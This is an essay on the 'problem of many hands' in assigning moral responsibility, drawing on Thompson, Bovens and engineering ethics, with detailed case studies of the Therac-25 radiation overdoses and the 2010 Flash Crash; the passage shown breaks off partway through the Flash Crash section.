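# The problem of many hands applied to interacting AI systems

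## What the problem of many hands is, and where the idea came from

The problem of many hands arises when many people contribute to an outcome, usually a harmful one, and either no individual can reasonably be held responsible for it or nobody can find out who is. The American political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem in a 1980 paper about government officials. Scholars of public administration took up the idea, and later so did philosophers of engineering and computing, since many people also contribute to a bridge or a piece of medical software that injures someone. The same question now comes up about artificial intelligence, where one company may train a model, other companies build products on it, and users run programs that interact with other people's programs.

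*The Problem of Many Hands*, a page from a responsible innovation course on TU Delft OpenCourseWare, illustrates the problem with an invented case about a new fire-resistant material. Person A studies the material's atomic properties in a laboratory. The fire brigade hires person B to design a new outfit for its firefighters, and B uses the material. Person C is the director who hired B, and person D cleans the outfits. The material turns out to cause cancer once it has touched washing powder, and D dies.

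According to the course, the four together caused the death, and nobody can hold any one of them responsible for it. The reason given next is slightly different: when several people take part, it is impossible to identify the single person who is responsible. These claims differ because a responsible person may exist even if nobody can identify them. The story also leaves out whether anyone could have learned about the washing powder beforehand and whose job it was to check, both of which matter.

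### Thompson's case for personal responsibility

In a modern government, many officials contribute in many ways to each decision, which Thompson argued makes it "difficult even in principle" to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson was responding to philosophers who, when they applied moral principles to public officials, worried mostly about "dirty hands", the possibility that public life requires an official to do things that would be wrong in private life. Thompson (2004) later complained in *The Problem of Many Hands* that the official in these discussions seemed a solitary figure who gathers the information and carries out the decision alone.

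Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, argued that the two usual responses to the problem both distort the notion of responsibility. One of them, the hierarchical model, assigns responsibility to whoever stands highest in the chain of authority. But superiors control their subordinates only imperfectly, and blaming the top can end an inquiry early. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, describes a familiar ritual in which a leader "takes responsibility", suffers few consequences, and thereby cuts short the search for the people who did something wrong. Something similar happens in business. When Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests came to light in 2015, its chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, quickly resigned, and Quartz's *When a company does something wrong* noted that he accepted responsibility while denying wrongdoing. He did lose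 his job, but his resignation did not show the public who in the company had done what.

Under the collective model, either everyone associated with the decision is equally responsible or the organisation itself is. An official who protested against a bad policy is then judged the same as one who pushed it through. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, sharpens the objection by arguing that if we hold only the organisation responsible, either all its members are equally blameworthy or all of them have an excuse. He also objects because individuals still suffer the consequences when an organisation pays, and individuals have to carry out any reforms that follow. He accepts fining organisations, and he thinks the long philosophical dispute over whether an organisation can be a moral agent has little practical bearing, since a government can fine a company either way.

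His alternative is personal responsibility. An individual is responsible for an outcome insofar as her acts or omissions are a cause of it (the causal criterion) and she does not act in ignorance or under compulsion (the volitional criterion). He tests these criteria against the excuses officials give and asks when each excuse should succeed.

The standard test of causation is the but-for test, which counts a contribution as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. In the Delft example everyone passes, assuming nobody else would have stepped in. There would have been no material without A's research, no commission without C, no outfit without B, and no cancer if D, the victim, had never washed the outfits. Because even the victim passes, the test cannot settle who is to blame. Thompson therefore borrows the philosopher Joel Feinberg's distinction between being one causal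 factor among many and being what we cite as "the cause". Citing someone as the cause requires a judgement about what we expect of a person in that position. An oil company's executive may have contributed less to a blowout than the rig crew did, and still count among its most important causes if his failures were a dereliction of duty.

The but-for test also supports the best-known excuse in the literature: "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." Inside organisations this is often true, because people are replaceable. Suppose one of ten clerks signs a permit that leads to harm, and any of the other nine would have signed it too. The harm does not depend on the first clerk, so by the but-for test he is not a cause of it. Any of the other clerks could have made the same excuse had they signed, so if the excuse is accepted, nobody is responsible for the permit. Thompson avoids this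 by adopting a different test, following the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, under which an act counts as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome in the absence of any other act sufficient to produce it. Without the nine other clerks, the first clerk's signature would have been necessary, so he is a cause. Later theorists have made tests of this kind precise enough to compute with.

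Some versions of the excuse are stronger. Wikisum's *Thompson*, a set of anonymous student notes on the 1980 paper archived by a political scientist who does not vouch for them, records that Thompson gave some weight to the claim that a replacement would have done worse. The example is Kurt Gerstein, a Nazi officer who stayed in his post to keep a worse man out of it. "It's not my job" can also succeed if the person's office really was far removed from the events. The case is harder for an adviser whose advice someone else acted on, and it depends on how much influence the adviser had.

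Whether we can hold an individual responsible also depends on how we describe the outcome. There may be no individual who caused the environmental damage from a massive oil spill, but there may well be one who failed to take the usual safety precautions in drilling the well. Similarly, we can redescribe the cleaner's death as a failure to wash a sample of the new material before putting it into service, and somebody is usually responsible for a failure like that.

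Under the volitional criterion, responsibility depends on whether the person could have done otherwise, and it comes in degrees. In Thompson's view, ignorance excuses a person only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive who did not foresee that a particular drilling team would skip a particular procedure is still not excused if he should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, for instance because the company rewarded speed. The more society has at stake, the stricter the standard of negligence may be.

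By this standard the Delft verdict looks hasty. B and C could hardly have predicted this chemical reaction, but anyone who issues work clothes knows that someone will wash them, so it's fair to ask whether a competent designer would test a new material with detergent. Whether leaving out that test was negligent depends on what safety tests normally cover and on whether a detergent test would have revealed the danger. Van de Poel and Sand, who write about responsibility for new technology, point to risks that nobody could have known about before they caused harm. If the reaction with washing powder was one of these, ignorance excuses all four people, and Thompson's criteria lead to the same conclusion as the course.

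Officials who plead compulsion usually say "I had no choice", but Thompson takes them to mean that they did not choose the options in front of them. He compares them with Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain is still responsible for which he chooses. Government regulators may have had to let oil companies drill in deep water, but they had the authority to make the companies spend more on safety in proportion to the risk.

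### Bovens's four models of accountability

Thompson asked whom we may justly blame. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, approached the problem from the side of the bodies that have to ask the questions, such as a parliament, a court, an auditor or the press, which he calls forums. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he defined accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify his conduct to a forum, the forum can question him and pass judgement, and he may face consequences.

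A forum sees an organisation from outside. Policies pass through committees and several desks before they take effect. New members adopt what they take to be the existing rules, add some of their own, and often leave before anyone can see how these work out. Bovens (2005), in *Public Accountability*, speaks of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". His book *The Quest for Responsibility* (1998) examines four ways a forum can still proceed.

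One response is to hold the organisation accountable as a legal person, which Bovens calls corporate accountability. This avoids having to find out who did what. But a sanction may come too late, harm innocent members as well as guilty ones, or be paid from public funds, and organisations do not reliably learn from punishment.

Under hierarchical accountability, the minister or chief executive answers to outsiders for everything and then deals with subordinates internally, so everyone knows whom to ask. But vital information reaches the top late or incomplete, and Britain, Australia and the Netherlands have tended to restrict a minister's answerability to matters the minister personally knew of and could influence.

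Under collective accountability, a forum may pick any member of a group and make that person answer for all of it. Bovens finds this hard to reconcile with ordinary moral intuitions. In the frauds at Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, it matters a great deal whether someone ordered the secret accounts, condoned the unofficial deposits as head of the financial department, or only processed data. The model suits small bodies that decide together, such as a cabinet.

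The last of the four is individual accountability, in which each person answers in proportion to their contribution, as a doctor does before a disciplinary tribunal. Bovens considers it the most morally adequate of the four. According to the book's blurb on the Portobello Bookshop's page for *The Quest for Responsibility*, he sees it as the most promising solution, but only if individuals have the chance to behave responsibly. Hierarchy and pressure from colleagues can take that chance away, so Bovens wants protected routes for people who need to object or blow the whistle.

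In the cleaner's case, the models differ on who should be held accountable. Under corporate accountability it is the fire brigade, and under hierarchical accountability it is C. Under collective accountability it could be any employee of the brigade, which absurdly includes the dead man. Individual accountability returns to Thompson's questions about who knew what, and it is the only model under which A could be held accountable, since A does not seem to work for the brigade. Bovens designed the models for large public organisations, which have a top level and a list of members. A chain of separate companies has neither, and a forum that tries to hold the companies accountable as legal persons will have several to choose from.

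### Definitions from engineering ethics

Engineering ethics inherited the problem partly through the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who in the 1990s counted many hands among the barriers to accountability in computing. The most systematic work since then comes from Ibo van de Poel and his colleagues in the Netherlands. *The Problem of Many Hands* (van de Poel, Nihlén Fahlquist and colleagues, 2011; in print 2012) uses climate change as its example and defines the problem as a gap in the distribution of responsibility that one may consider morally problematic. Whether a gap is morally problematic depends on the reasons for distributing responsibility, which depend in part on which sense of "responsibility" is meant.

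The group's 2015 book, *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, separates five senses of responsibility, which the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews sets out. Two concern what someone should see to from now on (forward-looking), and three concern what has already happened (backward-looking). The last column of the table below applies them to the cleaner.

| Sense | Direction | Meaning | In the cleaner's case |
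|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue | forward | Taking on obligations of one's own accord, with judgement, amid competing demands | B asks how the material behaves in the wash although no contract mentions it |
| Obligation | forward | Having to see to it that something happens or does not happen | Someone has the task of testing new materials; in the story, nobody seems to |
| Accountability | backward | Having to explain one's conduct to others and answer for it | C tells an inquiry why the brigade chose an untried material |
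| Blameworthiness | backward | Deserving blame | Anyone who knew of the danger, or carelessly failed to learn of it |
| Liability | backward | Having to pay for or repair a harm, with or without blame | The brigade, as employer, compensates the family |

Blameworthiness has the most demanding conditions, and writers in this field usually list five. The person must have the capacity to act responsibly (be a moral agent), have contributed causally to the harm, have known what she was doing or been in a position where she should have known, have acted freely, and have done something wrong. Thompson's two criteria cover most of this list. He could largely take capacity for granted because his subjects were adult officials, but it can't be taken for granted when some of the contributors are computer programs. In the Delft story, all four people have the capacity, all four contributed, and nothing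 suggests that anyone forced them. The case for blame fails on the knowledge condition, and also on the wrongdoing condition unless somebody had a duty to run the missing test.

Accountability and liability have weaker conditions. C can owe an explanation without having done anything wrong, and an employer can owe compensation when nobody is at fault. A group may therefore have a gap in one sense of responsibility but not in another, which matters for the 2011 definition. If nobody could have known about the washing powder, nobody deserves blame, and if the point of blaming is to give wrongdoers what they deserve, nothing is missing. If the point is to support the family, a gap in liability is serious. If the point is to prevent the next death, the worst gap is in forward-looking responsibility, because no one had the task of testing the material and perhaps no one has it now. Under this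 definition, the cleaner's death can pose the problem of many hands for liability and forward-looking responsibility but not for blame.

Under the 2015 book's stricter definition, the problem occurs when a collective can reasonably bear moral responsibility for an outcome but none of the individuals in it can. The book recognises three kinds of collective that can bear such responsibility: organised groups, people engaged in a joint action, and occasional collections. The first two, unlike a mere crowd, have a collective aim, which each individual holds in mind but only the group can achieve. An occasional collection has no such aim, but we can reasonably expect its members to organise themselves to avoid a harm or do some good. The book's case study of an occasional collection is a manure-processing facility in the Netherlands, which involved individual farmers, agricultural organisations,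 the Ministry of Agriculture and the European Community.

The definition leaves unclear what it means for a collective to be responsible, as the reviewer also noticed. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* points out that "collective responsibility" can mean either that several individuals each bear some responsibility or that the community or organisation bears it as an agent. In a problem of many hands as the 2015 book defines it, the individuals are not responsible, so the group has to be. Yet the book avoids the idea of group minds, and the reviewer thought it should have said more about how far a collective reduces to its members. The question may not matter for a company with a board and procedures, but it is hard to see what would bear the responsibility in an occasional collection, which by definition has not yet organised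 itself.

A, B, C and D probably do not form a collective in any of these ways. They are not an organised group. B and C share the aim of producing a new outfit, but A was doing basic research and may never have heard of the brigade. They would be an occasional collection if we could have expected them to get together and prevent the harm, but it is difficult to see why we should expect that when they had no reason for suspicion. In that case no collective is responsible, and by the 2015 definition the Delft example is a terrible accident rather than an instance of the problem it is meant to illustrate. The result changes if we leave A out and consider only the fire brigade. A brigade that puts new materials into service without any procedure for vetting them may well be responsible for that omission, even if no particular employee had a duty to set up such a procedure, and then the definition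 fits exactly. So the answer can depend on where one draws the boundary of the group, and nothing in the story settles that.

### An unknown culprit and no culprit

If A had seen a test result showing the reaction with detergent and put it in a drawer, A would meet all five conditions for blame, and the family's only difficulty would be that they cannot see into the laboratory. Bovens's forum, looking at an organisation from outside, is in the same position. The same difficulty arises in the backward-looking variety of the problem that *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* reports from van de Poel and Zwart, in which something has gone wrong and the responsible person is unknown. Evidence helps in these cases, whether it comes from records, witnesses or an investigator with the power to demand documents.

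A responsibility gap, which some authors call a "responsibility void", exists when someone ought to be responsible for an outcome but nobody meets the conditions. For example, if nobody could have known what would happen, no amount of evidence will identify a culprit. The 2015 definition covers such gaps. Thompson's original wording, which refers to the difficulty of *identifying* who is responsible, is closer to the case of an unknown culprit. An engineering-ethics textbook from Oxford University Press, *The problem of many hands*, covers both by calling it "difficult or impossible" to assign responsibility to each member of a group. The two situations look alike from outside but need different remedies. Better records can't close a true gap, which can only be closed by giving someone a duty beforehand or making someone liable regardless of fault.

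An official report that names nobody doesn't show that nobody was at fault. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States Congress set up a ten-member commission, which interviewed hundreds of people and published a 567-page report that passed judgement on no individual. The commissioners wrote that their aim was not to assign individual blame, and one of the co-chairs later gave the more practical reason that a list of bad actors would have "blown the commission apart". Thompson observes that the report describes the management failure in phrases such as "information was not shared", which don't tell a reader who failed to share it. He thinks the chances of finding individuals who had failed in their duties were better than people usually assume, even in a disaster of that size. Anyone who claims that a harm has no responsible author should therefore be able to show that somebody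 looked for one.

The philosophers Braham and van Hees are more broadly sceptical in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009). They discuss Thompson's problem alongside a "problem of no hands" that Philip Pettit claimed to have found, in which a collective agent is responsible but none of its members is. They argue that such conclusions are too quick and result mainly from the method used to reach them. In other work, they distinguish a responsibility void from fragmented responsibility, where at least some of the people responsible are responsible for different features of the outcome. The cleaner's case might be an example of fragmented responsibility. B could answer for choosing a material that nobody had tried in the wash, and C for running a brigade without a vetting procedure, while neither answers for "the death" as a whole. Outsiders who ask only about the death could easily mistake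 this for a void.

In both of the later papers, Thompson writes that even when every culprit is known and blamed as fully as possible, the enormity of an oil spill or a financial crisis still exceeds the sum of what the individuals did. His remedy is to appoint people in advance who must answer for how the organisation is set up. His observation seems right, but it shows a gap in blame only if blame ought to add up to the size of the harm, which isn't obvious. Small mistakes can have vast consequences without becoming large faults, and Thompson says in the 2004 chapter that degrees of fault need not correspond to shares of compensation. If blame need not match harm, what remains after an oil spill is mostly large costs to be paid and the work of preventing another spill.

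## The Therac-25 radiation machine: many hands in one piece of software

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer patients with radiation. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and three of them died as a result. Many people contributed to these injuries, but through a single program that one company owned and that did not interact with any other company's software. The software-safety researchers Leveson and Turner (1993) give the fullest account in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, which draws on lawsuits, letters and the files of American and Canadian regulators.

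### How the machine could overdose a patient

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government, made the Therac-25. The machine treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons and deeper ones with X-rays, which it made by firing the electrons at a target. X-ray treatment needed an electron current about 100 times stronger, because the filter that evens out the X-ray beam absorbs so much of it. A turntable moved the equipment for each treatment into the beam's path, either magnets to spread the electron beam or the target and filter for X-rays. If the strong current came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient received a concentrated and potentially lethal dose.

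AECL had built two earlier machines, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, with the French company CGR. Both could work without a computer and had interlocks, devices that physically prevent the beam from starting when something is out of place. On the Therac-25, AECL replaced many of these interlocks with software checks. One programmer wrote the software over several years, starting from Therac-6 code that dated back to 1972 and borrowing routines from the Therac-20. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know about the borrowed routines. The company's March 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It gave the event "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of one in a hundred billion, without justification.

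The fault that killed two patients at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler depended on how fast the operator typed. On 21 March 1986 an experienced operator entered "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed the return key through the remaining fields within about eight seconds. The machine took about that long to set its magnets, but the program checked for corrections only during the first part of that time. One task had already loaded the beam settings for X-rays, while another, running concurrently, read the correction and moved the turntable to the electron position. The program did not check whether the beam settings matched the turntable position.

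The prescription was 180 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation). Later simulations put the actual dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, delivered in less than a second to about one square centimetre of the man's back. The beam was so strong that it overwhelmed the dose sensors, and the screen showed an underdose. It also showed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and a "treatment pause", so the operator pressed the "P" key to proceed, as she usually did. The patient was getting up to find help when he felt a second shock in his arm. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken.

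The last overdose, at Yakima in Washington State, had a different cause. The program checked the turntable's position only if a number stored in memory was not zero. It added one to this number on each pass, but the memory location could hold nothing above 255, so on every 256th pass the number rolled over to zero and the program skipped the check. On 17 January 1987 an operator gave the command to move the turntable into position for treatment just as the number rolled over to zero.

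The older Therac-20 contained the same editing fault as the Therac-25 in Tyler. At the University of Chicago, a Therac-20 blew fuses whenever a new class of students began to use it, and the physicist Frank Borger traced this to the students' unusual ways of correcting their entries. Nobody was hurt, because hardware circuits kept the beam from turning on. This comparison is the best evidence about causes in the case. It shows that the deaths in Tyler required both the coding error and AECL's decision to leave out the hardware that made the same error harmless in the Therac-20.

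### The six accidents and the maker's replies

| Accident | Patient | AECL's explanation at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | Lost a breast and the use of an arm | The fault that the hospital's physicist suspected was not possible |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | Severe hip injury; died of her cancer that November | A failed switch, although tests could not reproduce the failure |
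| Yakima, December 1985 | Chronic skin ulcer; survived | Neither a malfunction nor an operator error could have done it |
| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | Paralysis; died five months later | An overdose was impossible; perhaps an electrical problem |
| Tyler, April 1986 | Brain injury; died three weeks later | A software fault, once the hospital had shown how to reproduce it |
| Yakima, January 1987 | Chest burn; already terminally ill, died in April | A software fault, after a week of checking the hardware |

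After the Hamilton accident, AECL wrote to four American users and told them to check part of the machine by eye, without mentioning that a patient had been injured. It then modified the switches and claimed that this had made the machine safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", although it told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it could not be sure what had caused the accident. The claim misled staff at the Yakima hospital. When the first patient injured there developed a burn, they considered whether her chemotherapy had caused it and even X-rayed her heating pad. The hospital's physicist later wrote that they had not believed it was an overdose because of the promised improvement.

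In February 1986, AECL assured Yakima in writing that there had "apparently been no other instances of similar damage", although it already knew of the injury in Hamilton. It later told the FDA that it first heard of the Marietta patient's lawsuit in March 1986, but Leveson and Turner conclude that some of its administrators must have known by November 1985, when she filed it. Fritz Hager, the physicist in Tyler, says that after the first accident there, AECL's staff also told him there had been no similar cases. An outside engineering firm found no electrical problem, and the hospital returned the machine to service on 7 April, four days before it overdosed a second man.

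### What each party did and knew

AECL also declined or delayed several safety measures. In November 1985, Canada's radiation regulator demanded that a dose malfunction stop treatment completely, so that operators could no longer resume it by pressing a single key. AECL instead cut the number of permitted retries from five to three. The regulator, a consultant for the Hamilton clinic and the clinic's lawyer all asked for an independent device to check the turntable's position, but AECL did not install one until after the accidents. When a clinic in Vancouver added its own hardware interlock, AECL called it redundant.

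Almost nothing is known about the programmer, who left AECL in 1986. AECL employees who testified in one lawsuit could not describe the programmer's education or experience, and the parties settled before the lawyers could question the programmer. We therefore don't know whether the programmer worked carelessly or asked for reviews and tests that the company refused to pay for.

The operators were the last people to act before each overdose, and they knew the least about the danger. A therapist at one clinic reported 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, none of them harmful. An operator involved in one overdose testified that her instructors had described so many safety mechanisms that she thought it virtually impossible to overdose anyone. Pressing the usual key under those conditions is hard to call negligent.

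Hospitals had a mixed record. Staff in Tyler treated a patient they could neither see nor hear from outside the room, and somebody there should answer for that. At Marietta, the feature that printed treatment data was switched off, so there was no printed record of the first overdose. But the Tyler hospital also found the editing fault. After the second accident there, Hager took the machine out of service and worked with the operator until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. An AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained that the operator had to type quickly.

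The FDA had not tested the machine before AECL sold it. For a device of this kind, a company only had to notify the agency and show that the product was substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Manufacturers had to report serious injuries, but hospitals did not (Congress changed this in 1990), and the FDA apparently heard about the Marietta accident only after those in Tyler. It declared the machine defective on 2 May 1986 and pressed AECL for better corrections, but it advised against routine use only in February 1987, after the sixth overdose. An AECL manager said that the changes planned after Tyler, which had not yet been installed, would have prevented that overdose. When this last accident happened, the FDA already knew of a lethal defect but was allowing treatment to continue under interim instructions, because the machine also treated people with cancer. Leveson and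 Turner think there is no simple rule for when to ban such a device.

### Nissenbaum's four barriers to accountability

Helen Nissenbaum used the Therac-25 in a 1996 essay to explain why nobody seems to answer for harm caused by computers. She names four barriers to accountability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* summarises along with related work. Other researchers revised the list for machine learning in 2022.

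The first barrier is many hands. In Nissenbaum's version, the person at fault is typically a programmer or designer, while a user's act sets off the harm. The Tyler accidents fit this description if we consider only the programmer and the operator. Reused code adds more people, who may never coordinate with each other. Engineers working on the Therac-6 and Therac-20 could not have known that a later machine would run their routines without the old interlocks.

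Nissenbaum's second barrier, bugs, arises when people treat programming errors as a fact of life and therefore excusable, especially where there is no clear standard of negligence. AECL's 1983 analysis, which left such errors out, is an example. Leveson and Turner also believe that there will always be another bug, but they conclude that designers must therefore make sure no single software error can kill. The logic seems right to me, and it weakens the excuse considerably, because the more inevitable bugs are, the less anyone can claim that a particular one was unforeseeable.

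People are tempted to blame the computer because it is often the immediate cause and has taken over a job for which people used to answer. In this case, AECL and the hospitals suspected nearly everything except the software for almost a year, including a switch, an electric shock and the heating pad. Once they had found the coding errors, most published accounts blamed a "software error" and stopped there, according to Leveson and Turner. Overlooking the software and later blaming it alone both diverted attention from the same management decisions.

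The fourth barrier, ownership without liability, arises when companies claim the rights of owners over software without accepting responsibility for what it does. It fits the Therac-25 only in part, because patients and their families did sue, and AECL settled at least some of the suits. But AECL also claimed proprietary rights in the software's design and refused to show users the source code. When users asked who had reviewed the program independently, AECL's representative said that two outside experts had, but could not name them. In this case, ownership rights mainly helped the company keep evidence from the people trying to explain the injuries.

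Nissenbaum's first remedy is a standard of care, meaning guidelines for producing safer and more reliable systems. An investigator could then ask whether the maker had followed accepted practice, instead of arguing about whether bugs are normal. Leveson and Turner support requirements such as documentation, testing of individual modules and audit trails, but warn that some companies do only what the standard requires and regard their duty as done. Progress has been slow. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25* that many people still believed software does not fail, and that companies still often replaced hardware interlocks with software.

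She also argued for strict liability for software, under which a producer pays for harm from a defective product even if nobody can prove fault. Such a rule would have especially helped the patients injured in Marietta, in Hamilton and in the first Yakima accident, since nobody can now determine which error in the program injured them. It would also have given AECL a financial reason to follow up the first telephone call from Marietta.

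Compensation does not explain what went wrong, however, so Nissenbaum wanted to keep accountability separate from liability to compensate. In the Therac-25 lawsuits, for example, a settlement compensated one family but also ended the only proceeding in which the programmer might have had to testify. Her last recommendation is to presume that someone is answerable for a malfunction unless careful consideration shows that it was nobody's fault.

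### Hidden fault or a true gap

AECL met the conditions for blame at least from early 1986 on, so the Therac-25 was not a responsibility gap from then on. By then AECL had heard of several injuries, had received specific requests for safeguards and was free to act on them, yet it told hospitals that there had been no similar cases. A hospital that knew about Hamilton and Marietta would have had good reason to stop using the machine after its first strange burn. The hospital in Tyler and the FDA were also at fault, in my judgement, though less seriously, and their faults do not reduce AECL's.

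The people inside AECL are harder to name. The technical support supervisor who signed the letter to Yakima may not have known about the other patients, since FDA investigators found that the company had no mechanism for following up reports of accidents. But the supervisor also wrote that the matter had gone to AECL's Hazards Committee, whose members ought to have known, and somebody was in charge of a company that sold radiation machines without such a mechanism. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that there was never an official investigation, so information about the software's development and management is incomplete. An official inquiry could probably have found these people, so this is a case of unknown culprits.

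AECL has its best defence for the first overdose, because nobody had yet complained of an injury. Even then, I don't think the design was excusable, though we may be judging it with hindsight and Leveson and Turner call the company's mistakes fairly common. AECL's previous machine had independent hardware protection, so the company knew how to build a safer one, and it was already a basic engineering principle that a single failure should not cause an accident. The programmer's part may be excusable, but there isn't enough surviving evidence to tell.

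## The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010: how the trading programs interacted

The Flash Crash involved programs belonging to many separate firms, whereas the Therac-25 patients were injured by faults in one company's program. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the firms' programs affected one another through a shared market, and the price of the main US stock index future fell by more than 5% in under five minutes. It regained nearly all of the loss within about half an hour, but in the meantime some investors had sold shares for a cent each.

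Most of what we know about the crash comes from two studies. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) is a reconstruction of the afternoon by staff at two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures markets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share markets. *The Flash Crash* (2017), a Journal of Finance paper by the economists Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examines four days of trading account by account. The studies are not independent, because the regulators' staff relied partly on an early version of the economists' analysis, and Kirilenko was working for the CFTC at the time.

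### The E-mini, the order book and high-frequency traders

In a futures contract, two parties fix a price today for something they will exchange on a later date. The E-mini is a future on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. When the contract expires, the parties settle the difference in cash instead of delivering shares. Each index point is worth $50, so at an index level of 1,100, one contract covers $55,000 of shares. A fund that owns shares can hedge against a fall by selling E-minis, because if the market falls, it will gain on the futures roughly what it loses on the shares.

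The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) runs the only platform on which the E-mini trades. Its computer keeps an order book, a list of the offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted, and fills the best-priced offers first. Suppose the book holds offers to buy 50 contracts at 1,100.00 and 80 at 1,099.75, one price step lower. Someone who sells 100 contracts at once will sell 50 at each price. If buyers wanted only 10 contracts at each step, the same sale would go through ten steps and push the price down by more than two points. Traders call the quantity waiting in the book its depth, and in a deep market a large sale barely moves the price.

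Much of the depth comes from market makers, who offer to buy and sell at the same time and earn the gap between the two prices. A market maker who buys at 1,100.00 and sells at 1,100.25 makes $12.50 per contract. If the price drops by a full point before the sale, it loses $50 per contract. Market makers therefore try to hold few contracts and become reluctant to buy when they already hold many. Some exchanges oblige certain market makers to keep quoting prices in bad times, but nobody in the E-mini market had such a duty.

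High-frequency traders are firms whose computers rapidly buy and sell very large numbers of contracts, holding each one only briefly. Much of what they do resembles market making, but they can also profit from being faster than other traders. If the price is about to rise, a fast firm can buy at a slower firm's outdated price before the slower firm can withdraw its offer.

### The sell program

The market was already nervous that day because of the Greek debt crisis. The CFTC and SEC staffs reported that buy orders in the E-mini book had fallen from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m. Eastern time.

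At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares that it owned. It used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, without regard to price or time. The sale produced the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position since the start of the year. In an earlier sale of this size, the company had combined orders entered by hand with programs that considered price and time as well as volume, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours. On 6 May, the program finished in about 20 minutes.

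A volume rule is a common-sense way to sell a lot without disturbing the market, since heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers. But the program's own sales add to the volume, and so do resales of those contracts. Suppose other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute and the program sells 9% of the previous minute's volume, so it starts by selling 900. If investors buy and keep these contracts, total volume rises to 10,900 and the program sells 981 in the next minute. Its sales soon settle at about 989 a minute. If trading firms instead buy the contracts and resell them, the same 900 contracts may be counted in the volume several times.

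| Times each contract changes hands | Program sells in minute 1 | Minute 2 | Minute 3 | Minute 4 | After that |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 981 | 988 | 989 | Settles at about 989 |
| 5 | 900 | 1,305 | 1,487 | 1,569 | Settles at about 1,636 |
| 12 | 900 | 1,872 | 2,922 | 4,056 | Keeps growing until the order is complete |

The tipping point in this example is about 11 changes of hands, because 9% of 11 is roughly one. If each contract the program sells changes hands more often than that, it generates enough volume to trigger the sale of more than one further contract in the next minute. The number of investors who want to own the contracts is the same in every row. These figures are invented, and on the day volume also rose for reasons unrelated to the program, such as other investors selling. But they show how the program could sell faster and faster while buyers were becoming scarce.

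### From 2:41 to 2:45:33

High-frequency traders and other intermediaries were probably the first buyers of the sell program's contracts. The high-frequency firms built up a combined holding of about 3,300 contracts, close to the most they ever held. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them, competing for buyers with the sell program. In the same minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, over a third of the market's volume, and the sell program sped up in response. The E-mini lost about 3% in these four minutes.

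The fastest part of the fall came next. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all trading in those 14 seconds, yet their combined holding grew by only about 200. They were largely passing the same contracts back and forth, which the CFTC and SEC staffs compared to a game of hot potato. Despite the heavy trading, the buy orders in the book had dwindled to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the depth at the start of the day. The price fell another 1.7% in about 15 seconds to its low for the day, 1,056.

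At 2:45:28, a safeguard on the exchange's platform, the Stop Logic Functionality, halted trading for five seconds. It guards against cascades of stop orders, which are instructions to sell automatically once the price falls to a certain level. Each sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next one. The safeguard stops trading when a cascade would move the price too far, which for the E-mini meant more than six index points. During the pause, traders could submit, change or cancel orders, but the exchange executed none of them. It then reopened the market with an auction, as it does at the start of each trading day.

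Trading resumed at 2:45:33. Prices steadied, then began to rise, and by 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to its price before the drop. Since the sale was still under way and traders were still nervous, the pause probably helped by giving buyers time to return to the order book. The report doesn't isolate the pause's effect, though, and no one can test what would have happened without it.

The sell program kept running until about 2:51. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, so it must have sold the other 40,000 or so in the next six minutes, at more than twice the earlier rate, while the price was climbing. Heavy selling by the program was therefore not enough to push the price down when buyers were present. Other investors were also selling during the fall. From 2:32 to 2:45, investors who were reducing their positions sold more than 80,000 contracts net, while investors on the other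 side bought about 50,000. Researchers have since disputed how much of the crash this one order caused.

### How the fall reached individual shares

Prices of futures and shares stay in line because some traders, called arbitrageurs, buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. When the E-mini fell below the value of the shares behind it, arbitrageurs bought E-minis and sold either the shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. Their trades absorbed some of the selling in the E-mini and passed it on to the share markets. SPY fell by more than 6% between 2:41 and 2:45:27.

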